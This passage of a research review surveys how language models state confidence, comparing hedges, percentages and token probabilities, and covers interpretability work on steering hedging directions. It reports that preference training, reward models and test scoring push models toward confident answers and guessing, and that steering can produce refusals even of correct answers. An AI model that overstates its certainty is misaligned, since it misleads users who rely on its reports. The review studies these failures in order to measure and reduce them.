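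Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least confident phrasings higher values than the other groups did. The study may understate such differences because it excluded readers who gave a confident phrase a minimum below 40% or an unconfident one a maximum above 60%. This removed three of the ten Hindi speakers, two of the Chinese speakers and one of the Japanese speakers, but no Europeans. Some of the excluded readers may have been careless, but others may have understood the phrases differently.

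The main experiment used 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language. It covered four signals:

- the probability of the chosen option letter
- the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer
- a phrase describing the model's confidence, which software converted to a distribution by finding similar phrases that people had rated
- a percentage

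Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, the phrases and then the percentages. The models favoured multiples of five in their percentages, and both the phrases and the percentages sometimes implied a confidence below 25%, which makes little sense for the best of four options. The phrases are closer to stated confidence in words than to ordinary hedges, because the prompt asked for them on a separate line after the answer.

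Different prompts may explain part of the gap between the signals. The option probabilities had an average ECE of 0.11 with a plain prompt, but 0.28 when the prompt gave five examples and the reply also had to describe confidence. Zhang and colleagues had found much smaller effects. In their tests, asking for a numerical confidence shifted the probabilities of base models slightly and did not change those of instruction-tuned models.

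Which signal is better calibrated also depends on the type of question. Terranova and colleagues gave five instruction-tuned models questions without answer options and measured internal confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. This measure had an ECE of 0.537, worse than the 0.490 for the phrases. Neither signal was very useful, since both had an AUROC of about 0.56 and the models answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly.

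The models were best calibrated in English of the seven languages, though the lead over French was not statistically significant. They were also more accurate in English, but language still predicted calibration error after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This was clearest for phrases the models produced without examples, whereas the calibration of percentages mostly followed accuracy. Converting phrases to numbers could explain some of the difference, because it relies on a multilingual model that may measure similarity in an English-centred way.

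### Hedges and numbers in the same reply

Tao and colleagues had made a similar comparison in May 2025, using hedges within the replies themselves. They gave 80 models a hard multiple-choice test, MMLU-Pro, and asked for a short explanation, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt also told the models to hedge if uncertain. The researchers then removed the confidence number and had Llama 4 Maverick rate how sure each reply sounded.

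Averaged over all the models, hedges beat both numbers and token probabilities, by about 10% on ECE and on AUROC. The results for individual models are less favourable to hedges:

| Model | ECE, numbers | ECE, hedges | AUROC, numbers | AUROC, hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.495 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.663 | 0.356 | 0.526 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.361 | 0.334 | 0.599 | 0.755 |
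| Qwen3 32B | 0.228 | 0.218 | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.755 | 0.747 |
| Grok 3 beta | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.790 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.776 | 0.741 |

The advantage of hedges over numbers comes mostly from small models. In the stronger ones, numbers separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as hedges did, or slightly better. It would be odd if a model with 0.6 billion parameters hedged more informatively than one with 32 billion. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty. The judge tended to rate such replies as very uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so the high AUROC partly measures how well the judge spots bad replies.

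Terranova and colleagues used software that converted the phrase to a number without evaluating the answer, so such clues could not affect the conversion. Their finding that phrases were better calibrated than percentages is therefore clearer evidence in favor of words, at least in small open models.

Token probabilities came first in Terranova and colleagues' study but did worse than hedges in Tao and colleagues' study, probably because the two studies measured them differently. Tao and colleagues averaged them over the whole reply, including the explanation. When Terranova and colleagues averaged them over a free-text answer, they got the same result as Tao and colleagues. Repeated sampling did well in both studies. For Qwen3 32B, Tao and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.817 with repeated sampling, both much better than for the model's hedges.

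### Whether instruction tuning helps

In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues found that the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback was better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that tuned chatbots' stated confidence was too high, possibly because models imitate how people talk about their confidence. These findings can both be true if tuning harms the calibration of token probabilities more than that of stated confidence.

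The two 2026 studies disagree about what tuning does to the numbers. Zhang and colleagues measured an average ECE of 0.287 for the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models and 0.191 for base models. Terranova and colleagues found that tuning consistently improved the calibration of both percentages and phrases. The designs differ in several ways:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Terranova and colleagues |
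|---|---|---|
| Form of confidence | Score from 0 to 10 | Percentage or phrase |
| Examples for base models | Two, with scores of 5 and 6 or 4 and 5 | None for percentages; none or five for phrases |
| Examples for tuned models | One, with a score of 2 | As for base models |
| Questions | Eight English classification tasks | Exam questions in seven languages |
| Models | Llama 2 to 3.2, Mistral, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 | Llama 3, Qwen3.5, Gemma 3, Aya Expanse, EuroLLM |

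A third study suggests how both results could arise. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared base and tuned versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions. They fixed the model's answer first, then used one prompt for both versions to ask for the probability that it was right. Stated confidence went up in all nine comparisons. Its ECE improved in six and got worse in three. Llama 3.1 8B did both:

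| Questions | Version | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science | Base | 82.2% | 49.2% | 33.0 points |
| Easy school science | Tuned | 82.2% | 90.4% | 8.5 points |
| MMLU | Base | 64.1% | 48.2% | 16.6 points |
| MMLU | Tuned | 68.4% | 91.8% | 23.7 points |

The base model's stated confidence was about 50% on both question sets, and the tuned model's was about 90% on both. This increase brought stated confidence closer to accuracy on the easy questions, but on the harder ones it went from too low to much too high. The change in expected calibration error (ECE) reflects the difficulty of the questions more than any improvement in how well the model judges its answers.

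The comparison between base and tuned models also depends on how the base models are prompted. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the base models saw examples with mid-scale scores, which probably kept their own scores down. The same study found that very high example scores pushed models towards answers of 8 to 10, so with different examples the base models might have looked as overconfident as the tuned ones. In Terranova and colleagues' study, base models had no examples to follow when giving percentages, and the researchers attributed the improvement from tuning to better instruction-following and more structured output. A base model that gives an arbitrary number because it can't interpret the format would be poorly calibrated whatever its internal confidence.

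The results of Tao and colleagues fit this explanation. Tuning lowered the ECE of stated numbers in all six pairs of Qwen3 models, for example from 0.335 to 0.266 at 14 billion parameters. But these base models were already very confident, so tuning had no low starting point to raise. If the models were overconfident at every level, their average stated confidence equals their accuracy plus the ECE, which is 93% for the 14-billion-parameter base model and 90% for the tuned one.

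Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, got the opposite result in all six pairs of models they tested. Averaged over the pairs, the ECE of stated percentages rose from 0.39 in the base models to 0.61 in the tuned ones in chat format. But they asked for the model's confidence in each of the four options in turn, and because only one of the four was correct, almost any general rise in confidence makes calibration worse.

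AUROC is a better measure here because adding the same amount to every stated number doesn't change it. AUROC for stated confidence rose with tuning in all six of Tao and colleagues' Qwen3 pairs, from 0.624 to 0.704 at 14 billion parameters, so tuning seems to have made those models' numbers more informative. The correlations in Zhang and colleagues' study were also slightly higher for tuned models (0.17 compared with 0.12), but the difference fell just short of significance.

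Studies disagree much less about how tuning affects token probabilities. Tuning made their calibration worse in all nine of Proskurina and colleagues' comparisons, and Terranova and colleagues report worse calibration for both token probabilities and repeated sampling. Tao and colleagues write that post-training improved calibration on all their measures, but their full results show the ECE of token probabilities rising in all six Qwen3 pairs, which agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' findings. The exceptions come from *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which used an approximate confidence measure for free-text answers and found better calibration in three of eight tuned models and worse calibration in the other five.

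Tuned models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be right. On MMLU, the average stated percentage was 18 points higher for answers in the model's turn. When the models chose a label from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points on the converted scale. For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 11 and 22 points. The researchers had inserted the answers, so the models were rating options they might never have chosen. When each of the four options was presented as the model's own answer, the confidence ratings added up to roughly 200% to 315%, though only one option could be right. Moving the answer to the user's turn improved calibration without retraining.

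### Why training may favour assertive wording

In preference training, people compare replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they would prefer. The language model is then trained to get high scores from the reward model. If people prefer confident replies, the reward model can learn to score those replies higher, and the language model can learn to produce them. Zhou and colleagues, in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), found that the human ratings in preference datasets were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often give higher scores to high-confidence replies, whether or not they are correct.

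*One Bias After Another* (2026) sets out how a reward model $r$ ought to rank four kinds of reply, where $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $U$ an expression of uncertainty:

$$r(C)\ge r(C{+}U)\ge r(I{+}U)\ge r(I)$$

Hedging should lower an answer's score when the answer is right and raise it when the answer is wrong. But all the reward models in the study gave wrong answers higher scores when they had no hedge.

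This reversal matters because it removes any reason to hedge. Suppose a hedge costs $c$ in reward when the answer is right and gains $g$ when it is wrong. For a model that is right with probability $p$, hedging pays when

$$(1-p)\,g>p\,c,\quad\text{or}\quad p<\frac{g}{g+c}$$

If hedging lowers the reward by 0.2 on correct answers and raises it by 0.3 on wrong ones, the model should hedge whenever its confidence is below 60%. If hedging lowers the reward on wrong answers too, the model should assert everything, whatever its confidence.

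Developers use language models as judges to score replies and choose training data, and these judges can also discourage hedging. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2025), Lee and colleagues found that judge models, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for expressing confidence or doubt, and more so for doubt.

Tests similarly affect whether a model answers at all. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance. The paper proposes announcing a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. With a threshold of 75%, an error loses three points, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it is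 more than 75% sure.

Stating a penalty for wrong answers isn't enough to make models abstain once they have learned to guess. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models with a stated penalty for wrong answers and the option to abstain. The models hardly ever used that option on arithmetic, medical or expert science questions, whatever the penalty.

This argument applies more clearly to "I don't know" than to "probably". A grader that checks only the final answer scores "probably 1998" the same as "1998", so right-or-wrong tests alone neither discourage hedges nor reward the model for choosing them carefully. The pressure against hedging has to come from raters, reward models or judges whose scores depend on the wording.

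Most of this evidence shows that assertive wording earns more reward, but it doesn't show that the reward made a particular model overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues came closer to showing this by comparing three Mistral models, but they measured repeated answers, not wording. Training can also make a model's wording more hesitant, as it did for the reasoning models that picked up their style from DeepSeek-R1.

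Instruction tuning may change the confidence a model states, but it doesn't seem to erase the information behind it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found directions in base models' activations that raise or lower stated confidence, and the same directions still worked in the instruction-tuned versions.

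## How likelihood and hedging are represented inside the network

The directions that change a model's stated confidence affect the numbers it gives, and hedging words may depend on something else in the network. A word such as "unlikely" could relate to how likely an event is, how sure the model is of its answer, or how sure the answer will sound, and a network could represent all three. For example, snow is improbable in the Sahara, but a model asked whether it has ever snowed there may be sure that it has and answer yes every time. However sure it is, it may write "Yes" or "I believe so". The three often go together in ordinary text, so a direction that researchers find for one may partly track another.

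### How likely an event is

In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of likelihood in 11 open models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They sorted events into four categories. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, and chilling it with fire is impossible. Chilling it "with yesterday" is inconceivable, because the phrase makes no sense.

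The researchers gave each model pairs of sentences that differ in little except their category, such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh". They recorded the activations $h$ at the final full stop, where the model has read the whole sentence, and averaged the differences over $n$ pairs:

$$\bar v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[h(x_i^{+})-h(x_i^{-})\bigr]$$

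If $x^+$ is always a probable sentence and $x^-$ an impossible one, $\bar v$ points from impossible towards probable. The researchers classified a new pair by computing $h\cdot\bar v$ for each sentence and labelling the one with the higher value as probable. They built a separate vector for every pair of categories and chose its layer by cross-validation.

All the vectors came from one dataset, in which the impossible events break laws of physics. The test sentences came from three others with different kinds of violation, such as a person born with two wings or a laptop that buys a teacher. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors separated every pair of categories at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. Sentence probability is often unreliable when a sentence contains words that commonly occur together. "The scientific research was funded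 by the microscope" contains related words but makes no sense, while the same sentence with "traveler" is merely odd. In such pairs, the nonsensical sentence systematically got the higher probability, but the vectors reliably identified the more plausible one. Results for smaller models were mixed.

The distinctions appeared in roughly the same order with increasing model size, training time, and layer depth. Models first separated nonsense from everything else, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. A model that cannot yet make the last distinction has little basis for choosing between "unlikely" and "impossible".

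The vectors also predicted how people classify events. Lepori and colleagues described each sentence by its position along three of the vectors and fitted a logistic regression to the share of people who chose each category, always predicting a sentence that they had held out. These are examples from Gemma 2 9B:

| Someone is about to... | People who called it possible | Prediction from vectors | Prediction from sentence probability |
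|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The predictions from sentence probability hardly change between events, while those from the vectors follow people's answers, including their disagreement about five days without sleep. The comparison somewhat favours the vectors, because the regression used three numbers per sentence from them but only one from probability. But the vectors also did better than three random directions or the three directions along which the activations varied most. Sentences' positions along the probable–improbable vector correlated strongly with people's ratings of how likely each event was, and less with other properties such as grammaticality.

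There is preliminary evidence that the vectors affect what a model writes. Gemma 2 2B normally completed "Someone measured the furniture using a" with "tape measure" or "ruler". When the researchers added the vector for impossible events, its completions included "telescope" and "microscope". The unsteered model also assigned lower probability to the steered text, and this probability fell in the expected order from the improbable vector to the inconceivable one. However, the researchers did not test random vectors, which might also make the text less probable.

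None of these experiments measured the model's confidence or its hedging. A model can place "fire chills a drink" low on the likelihood scale even when it is completely confident that this won't happen and says so without hedging.

### Hedges in the text a model reads

To understand "the drug might help", a model has to register the hedge, whatever it believes about the drug. Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025), in *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, tried to find where this happens in three instruction-tuned models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Despite the title, their 3,114 sentence pairs come from a collection of persuasive claims about subjects such as online privacy. Each prompt hides a verb and offers a certain and an uncertain replacement, for example "A) Must B) Might". One version of the prompt ends with the letter A and the other with B. The researchers measured the average distance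 between the two versions' activations at each layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{MSU}^{(\ell)}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl\|h_i^{(\ell,\text{certain})}-h_i^{(\ell,\text{uncertain})}\bigr\|$$

In Llama 3.2 1B, this distance grew from 2.67 in the first layer to 31.96 in the last. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that deeper layers encode linguistic uncertainty more strongly, but the evidence is weak. They took the activations at the last token, which is the letter A or B, so the distance may mostly reflect the difference between the two letters. Activation vectors also tend to get longer with depth, which would increase the distance between almost any two prompts. Testing pairs with two certain options, such as "must" and "should", would have shown how much of the growth is due to hedging.

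A more direct approach uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses one set of features for several models and lists one labeled "epistemic hedging: conjecture and possibility". The passages listed for it in Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 include the words "perhaps", "may" and "probably". The label fits only loosely, since two of the three Llama passages contain no hedge.

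### A direction that changes how sure a model sounds

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies the hedges that models write. It measures verbal uncertainty as 1 minus decisiveness, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" scores higher than "Bournemouth". The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and short factual questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA.

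They first told each model to answer in one sentence and to hedge if it was uncertain. Llama 3.1 70B rated how doubtful the answers sounded, and the researchers averaged these ratings for each question. They then took the questions with the most and the least doubtful answers, $\mathcal D_u$ and $\mathcal D_c$, and recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. The direction at layer $\ell$ is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

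$$\hat r^{(\ell)}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D_u|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D_u}h^{(\ell)}(x)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal D_c|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D_c}h^{(\ell)}(x),\qquad r^{(\ell)}=\frac{\hat r^{(\ell)}}{\|\hat r^{(\ell)}\|}$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for the doubtful questions and (0, 5) for the others. The difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, −0.8). To steer the model, the researchers add $\alpha$ times this direction to the activations of every token:

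$$h^{(\ell)}\leftarrow h^{(\ell)}+\alpha\,r^{(\ell)}$$

With $\alpha=2$, an activation of (1, 1) becomes (2.2, −0.6).

Positive values of $\alpha$ made the answers sound more doubtful and negative values made them sound less so, in all three models and on all three datasets. The same $\alpha$ changed Qwen2.5's answers less because its activation vectors are longer. From the middle layers onwards, the directions from the three datasets were very similar, and the one from TriviaQA also controlled how doubtful the answers sounded on the other two datasets.

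Language models both selected the questions and scored the steered answers, so the same error in judging doubt might have affected both steps. Ji and colleagues therefore built a second direction without using a model as a judge, using the similarity between answers and a list of doubtful phrases, and it had the same kind of effect.

A harder problem is that the direction may have more to do with refusing to answer than with hedging. For their later experiments, the researchers counted a question as uncertain if the verbal uncertainty of its answers averaged at least 0.9. The judge's instructions score "I don't know" as 1, but a reply containing "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" as only 0.4, so nearly all of a question's answers must be refusals to reach that average. The direction therefore runs mainly from plain answers to "I don't know", and words such as "probably" may or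 may not fall between the two.

In one example from the paper, the question was which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East. The model first named the Harlem River without a hedge. At a strength of $\alpha=0.14$, it wrote that it was uncertain about the third river but still named the Harlem. At 0.70, the hedge barely changed, to "not certain," and the answer stayed the same. At 1.4, the model refused to answer, writing that it couldn't verify the name.

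### How well the wording matches semantic entropy

Ji and colleagues compared verbal uncertainty with semantic entropy over ten sampled answers. These are the correlations before any steering:

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

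The near-zero correlation on PopQA is partly an artefact of semantic entropy. For a question about which TV creatures ate Blue String Pudding, all ten sampled replies amounted to "I don't know". Because they share one meaning, their entropy is zero, even though they sound as doubtful as possible. Llama 3.1 8B consistently refused 31% of PopQA questions this way, but only 1.4% of TriviaQA questions. Refusals can't explain every low value, however. Mistral refused about as many PopQA questions as Llama 3.1 70B, around 15%, but its correlation was much lower.

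The correlations also provide little evidence about how the models choose between hedges. Before steering, the models rarely hedged without refusing to answer, so the variation in verbal uncertainty came mostly from refusals.

### Steering the wording to match

Ji and colleagues then used the direction to bring the wording closer to semantic entropy. They divide the entropy $\mathrm{SE}$ by its maximum for $N$ samples, $\ln N$, and steer by the amount that it exceeds the verbal uncertainty $\mathrm{VU}$:

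$$\alpha(x)=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{SE}(x)}{\ln N}-\mathrm{VU}(x),\;0,\;\alpha_{\max}\right)$$

Suppose five of ten answers about BSkyB give 1998 and five give 1999. The entropy is 0.69 and its maximum is 2.30, so the first term, their ratio, is 0.30. If the model wrote the date without a hedge, its verbal uncertainty is 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.30. If it wrote "probably", which readers take to mean about 70%, its verbal uncertainty is 0.30, so $\alpha$ is 0 and the method changes nothing. Because $\alpha$ can't be negative, the method can only add doubt.

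The method steers only replies that a separate detector flags as likely errors. The detector is a logistic regression on semantic entropy and verbal uncertainty. Including verbal uncertainty raised its AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B by less than 0.01 on two datasets and by 0.045 on PopQA.

The results below are averages over the three datasets. A confident error is a wrong answer whose verbal uncertainty is below a threshold:

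| Model | Confident errors | Refusals | Correct answers | Correlation with semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 0.34 → 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 0.28 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 0.32 → 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 0.60 → 0.76 |

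Confident errors fell by roughly 30% on average, but much of that drop came from models answering fewer questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 percentage points, while wrong answers of any kind fell by 6.7. The remaining 3.4 points are wrong answers the model still gave but now hedged. The proportions were similar in Mistral. In Qwen2.5 and the larger Llama, hedging accounted for more than half the drop.

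Some of the new refusals replaced correct answers. When the model was asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, every sampled answer printed in the paper correctly named Auroras Encore, but the answers disagreed about the jockey and the winning time, which raised the semantic entropy to 1.83. The method steered the model because of this high entropy, but the model then refused on the grounds that it had no "real-time data access".

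Adding a random vector to Llama 3.1 8B on the same flagged questions also reduced confident errors. On TriviaQA it lowered them from 23.3% to 20.1%, almost as far as the hedging direction did (19.0%). The hedging direction had a clearer advantage on Natural Questions (26.2%, compared with 35.2% for random vectors) and PopQA (21.6%, compared with 28.8%).

### Control over wording is not a link to confidence

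A direction in a model's activations can change how sure the model sounds without carrying any information about how sure it is. In the Manhattan example, the model expressed doubt because the researchers had added a vector to its activations, which doesn't show that its hedging tracks its internal confidence.

The higher correlations after steering have the same limitation. The researchers calculated semantic entropy outside the network and used it to set $\alpha$, so they made the wording follow the entropy. In another version, linear probes predicted both quantities from the activations at the end of the question, which made sampling unnecessary. This version worked somewhat less well, reducing confident errors on PopQA to 29.7% instead of 21.6%. The probes show that information about semantic entropy is available before the model answers, but the researchers still supplied the connection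 from that information to the hedge. The correlation before steering is better evidence of a connection in the model itself, but it was moderate at best for the smaller models.

Braun, Loose and colleagues had similar success controlling recent reasoning models in *U-Space* (2026). They started from lists of words rather than questions, sorting expressions of doubt into four groups: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each group, they worked back through the network to find the activations that make those words more likely, then subtracted the activations that favour words of certainty. Adding the resulting directions to a model's activations could make it hedge even on simple questions.

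Braun and colleagues distinguish the uncertainty a model can put into words from the uncertainty in its next-token probabilities. They multiplied a measure of each, and the product predicted errors better than established methods on three reasoning models and four benchmarks. This suggests that the doubt directions carry some information about correctness, though the combined score doesn't show how much they contribute.

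The four directions that Braun and colleagues describe may also conflict with Ji and colleagues' proposal that doubt has a single direction. When Braun and colleagues compared prompts that create each kind of uncertainty without naming it, the differences in activations corresponded to different words, such as "ambiguous" for ambiguity and "controversial" for conflicting evidence. *The Value Axis* (2026) suggests that Ji and colleagues' direction may be part of a more general representation of whether the model is on the right track. For confidence stated as a number, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* also reports separate directions, with those for accuracy and stated confidence nearly perpendicular.

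### Assertion as the default

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, used puzzles in which the clues determine how certain the answer should be. For example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the clues rule out red and white, the pencil is in the blue box, but if they rule out only white, it might be in the blue box. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B 150 stories of the first kind and 300 of the second, and asked for the answer in three forms: a sentence, an answer that could be "I don't know", and a confidence score from 1 to 5.

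The model was consistently certain when the clues settled the answer, but when they didn't, it was wrongly certain in 14% of the sentences, in 27% of cases where it should have written "I don't know", and in 80% of the scores. The 14% excludes 61 replies that only listed the possible boxes or repeated the clues.

To find out what makes the model write "might", the researchers used transcoders, which approximate a layer's computation with many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ranked the features in layers 20 to 29 by how much their activity differed between the two kinds of story and by how strongly they pushed the next word towards "might" or "could" rather than "is" or "did". Either criterion alone could mislead. For example, a feature can be active only in uncertain stories without affecting the answer.

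The push towards "is" came from a broad set of features that were active in both certain and uncertain stories, while features specific to the certain ones contributed almost nothing. A small group of features specific to uncertain stories supplied most of the push towards "might", with 15 features accounting for half of it. Mazzaccara and colleagues therefore describe assertion as the model's default, which the uncertainty features have to override.

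They tested this by turning features down in stories that the model had answered correctly:

| Remaining activity of the top 20 uncertainty features | Uncertain stories still correct |
|---|---|
| 75% | 69% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 25% | 16% |
| 0% | 0% |

Turning down random features left 99% of these answers correct. Turning off the top 20 certainty features did not change the certain stories, as one would expect if no small group of features is responsible for assertion.

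The model's errors fit the same account. The uncertainty features made up 30% of feature activity when it correctly wrote "might", but only 17% when it wrongly wrote "is". This is better evidence of how the model normally works than the effect of turning features up, because nobody had interfered with the network. But it links the wording to the clues, not to internal confidence. The researchers didn't sample repeated answers, so they wouldn't have known if the model favoured one box in the uncertain stories.

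The features also work in other languages. When the researchers amplified them in stories the model had got wrong, its accuracy on uncertain stories rose from 64% to 71% in Chinese and from 44% to 57% in Italian. They also tested the features on questions based on Lepori and colleagues' events. The model had said it was "certainly possible" to chop a carrot using a sword, but after amplification it described "an unusual and impractical scenario". Stronger amplification added more doubt to answers about improbable events but not about probable ones. Some of this may be a change in how the model describes the event's likelihood, since "unusual" describes using a sword to chop a carrot, not the model's confidence.

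The effects of strongly amplifying a feature need cautious interpretation. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) amplified a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that seemed to represent disclaimers about being an AI. At one strength, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead of giving disclaimers. Features that produce "might" at normal levels may likewise have a different effect at three or five times those levels. This objection doesn't apply to the experiments that turned those features down.

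The default may also be weaker in larger models. In *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (2025), Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, who wrote the original stories, had eight models choose between "may" or "might" and "must" or "have to". Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were right 51% to 72% of the time, and those with 70 or 72 billion were right 80% to 95% of the time. Both groups did better when the correct answer was "must". Mazzaccara and colleagues tested only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

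### Words and numbers may take partly different routes

Amplifying the same 20 features threefold had very different effects on the three kinds of answer:

| Form of answer | Wrongly certain answers | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence with "is" or "might" | 34 | 32 |
| Answer or "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

The features that produce "might" also contribute to "I don't know", but they barely affect the score. Mazzaccara and colleagues attribute this to saturation. Among the wrong scores, the model already gave "5" an average probability of 0.95, which left the features little room to change the outcome.

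A rough calculation suggests that saturation isn't the whole explanation. In the sentences, amplification raised the average probability of an uncertain word from 0.11 to 0.95, a rise of about 5 in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The same rise would take the probability of a score below 5 from 0.05 to 0.89. If the features affected scores as strongly as they affect words, most scores should have dropped below 5, so the choice of score seems to depend largely on other features.

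The two routes may still be partly connected, since the expected score fell slightly as the researchers increased the amplification. They selected the features for their effect on "might" and "could", so they may have missed others that influence both words and scores. The scoring prompt was also ambiguous, because the model had to give its confidence in "the answer" without first giving one. A 5 could be reasonable if it referred to the conclusion that the pencil might be in the blue box, rather than to the claim that it was there.

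A model's numerical confidence rating can change even when the answer it is rating contains no hedging words. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used steering to raise and lower a model's stated confidence in short answers, after checking that none of them contained a word such as "maybe" or "probably".

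## When and where a model computes the confidence it states

When a model rates its answer "highly likely" to be right, it may work out the rating only when asked, or it may report an assessment it has already made. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, a Google DeepMind paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, investigates which of these happens. It also examines whether the rating just repeats the answer's token probabilities or draws on a separate evaluation of the answer.

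### The prompt, token by token

The main experiments used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned open model with 62 layers. The model first gave a short answer to each question. The researchers then put the question and answer into a new prompt and asked the model to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). Gemma got 77% of the questions right, and its ratings were moderately informative, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

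Four places in the prompt matter here. If the question is when BSkyB launched its digital service and the answer is 1998, they are:

| Position | What the network has processed by then |
|---|---|
| The answer, "1998" | The question and the answer |
| The newline after the answer | The same, plus the sign that the answer has ended |
| The token after the newline | The same, plus the first token of the rating instructions |
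| The final colon, after "Confidence" | The whole prompt |

The network produces the rating from its activations at the final colon. Attention, an operation that copies information between tokens' vectors, can bring in information from earlier tokens but never from later ones. The activations at the newline therefore can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes after it.

If the model works out its confidence only when asked, the newline should hold no confidence signal to manipulate. If the model has already stored an assessment there, changing the activations at the newline should change the rating. In that case, the effect should also appear in earlier layers at the newline than at the colon, because the information has to move from the newline to the colon.

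### Changing the stored signal

The researchers first computed a steering direction by taking the difference between Gemma's average activations for 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the newline raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token after the newline had no effect.

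Steering can push a network towards an output by a route it doesn't normally use, so the researchers next tested whether the model's own activations at the newline contain enough information to support a rating. They hid the answer by replacing its input vectors with averages from other questions, which made confidence fall to the lowest label. They then restored the original activations at a single position and layer. At layer 25, restoring the newline recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. For example, if hiding the answer had lowered a rating from 0.95 to 0.05, a 24.3% recovery would raise it to about 0.27. Restoring the colon in late layers recovered almost all the lost confidence, as expected, because the network produces the rating there.

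To test whether the model needs the information at the newline, the researchers replaced the newline's activations with their average over 100 questions, half with high ratings and half with low ones. This removed anything specific to the current answer from the newline but left the answer itself intact. The replacement partially disrupted the ratings, most of all at layer 25. Averaging the next token's activations had no effect.

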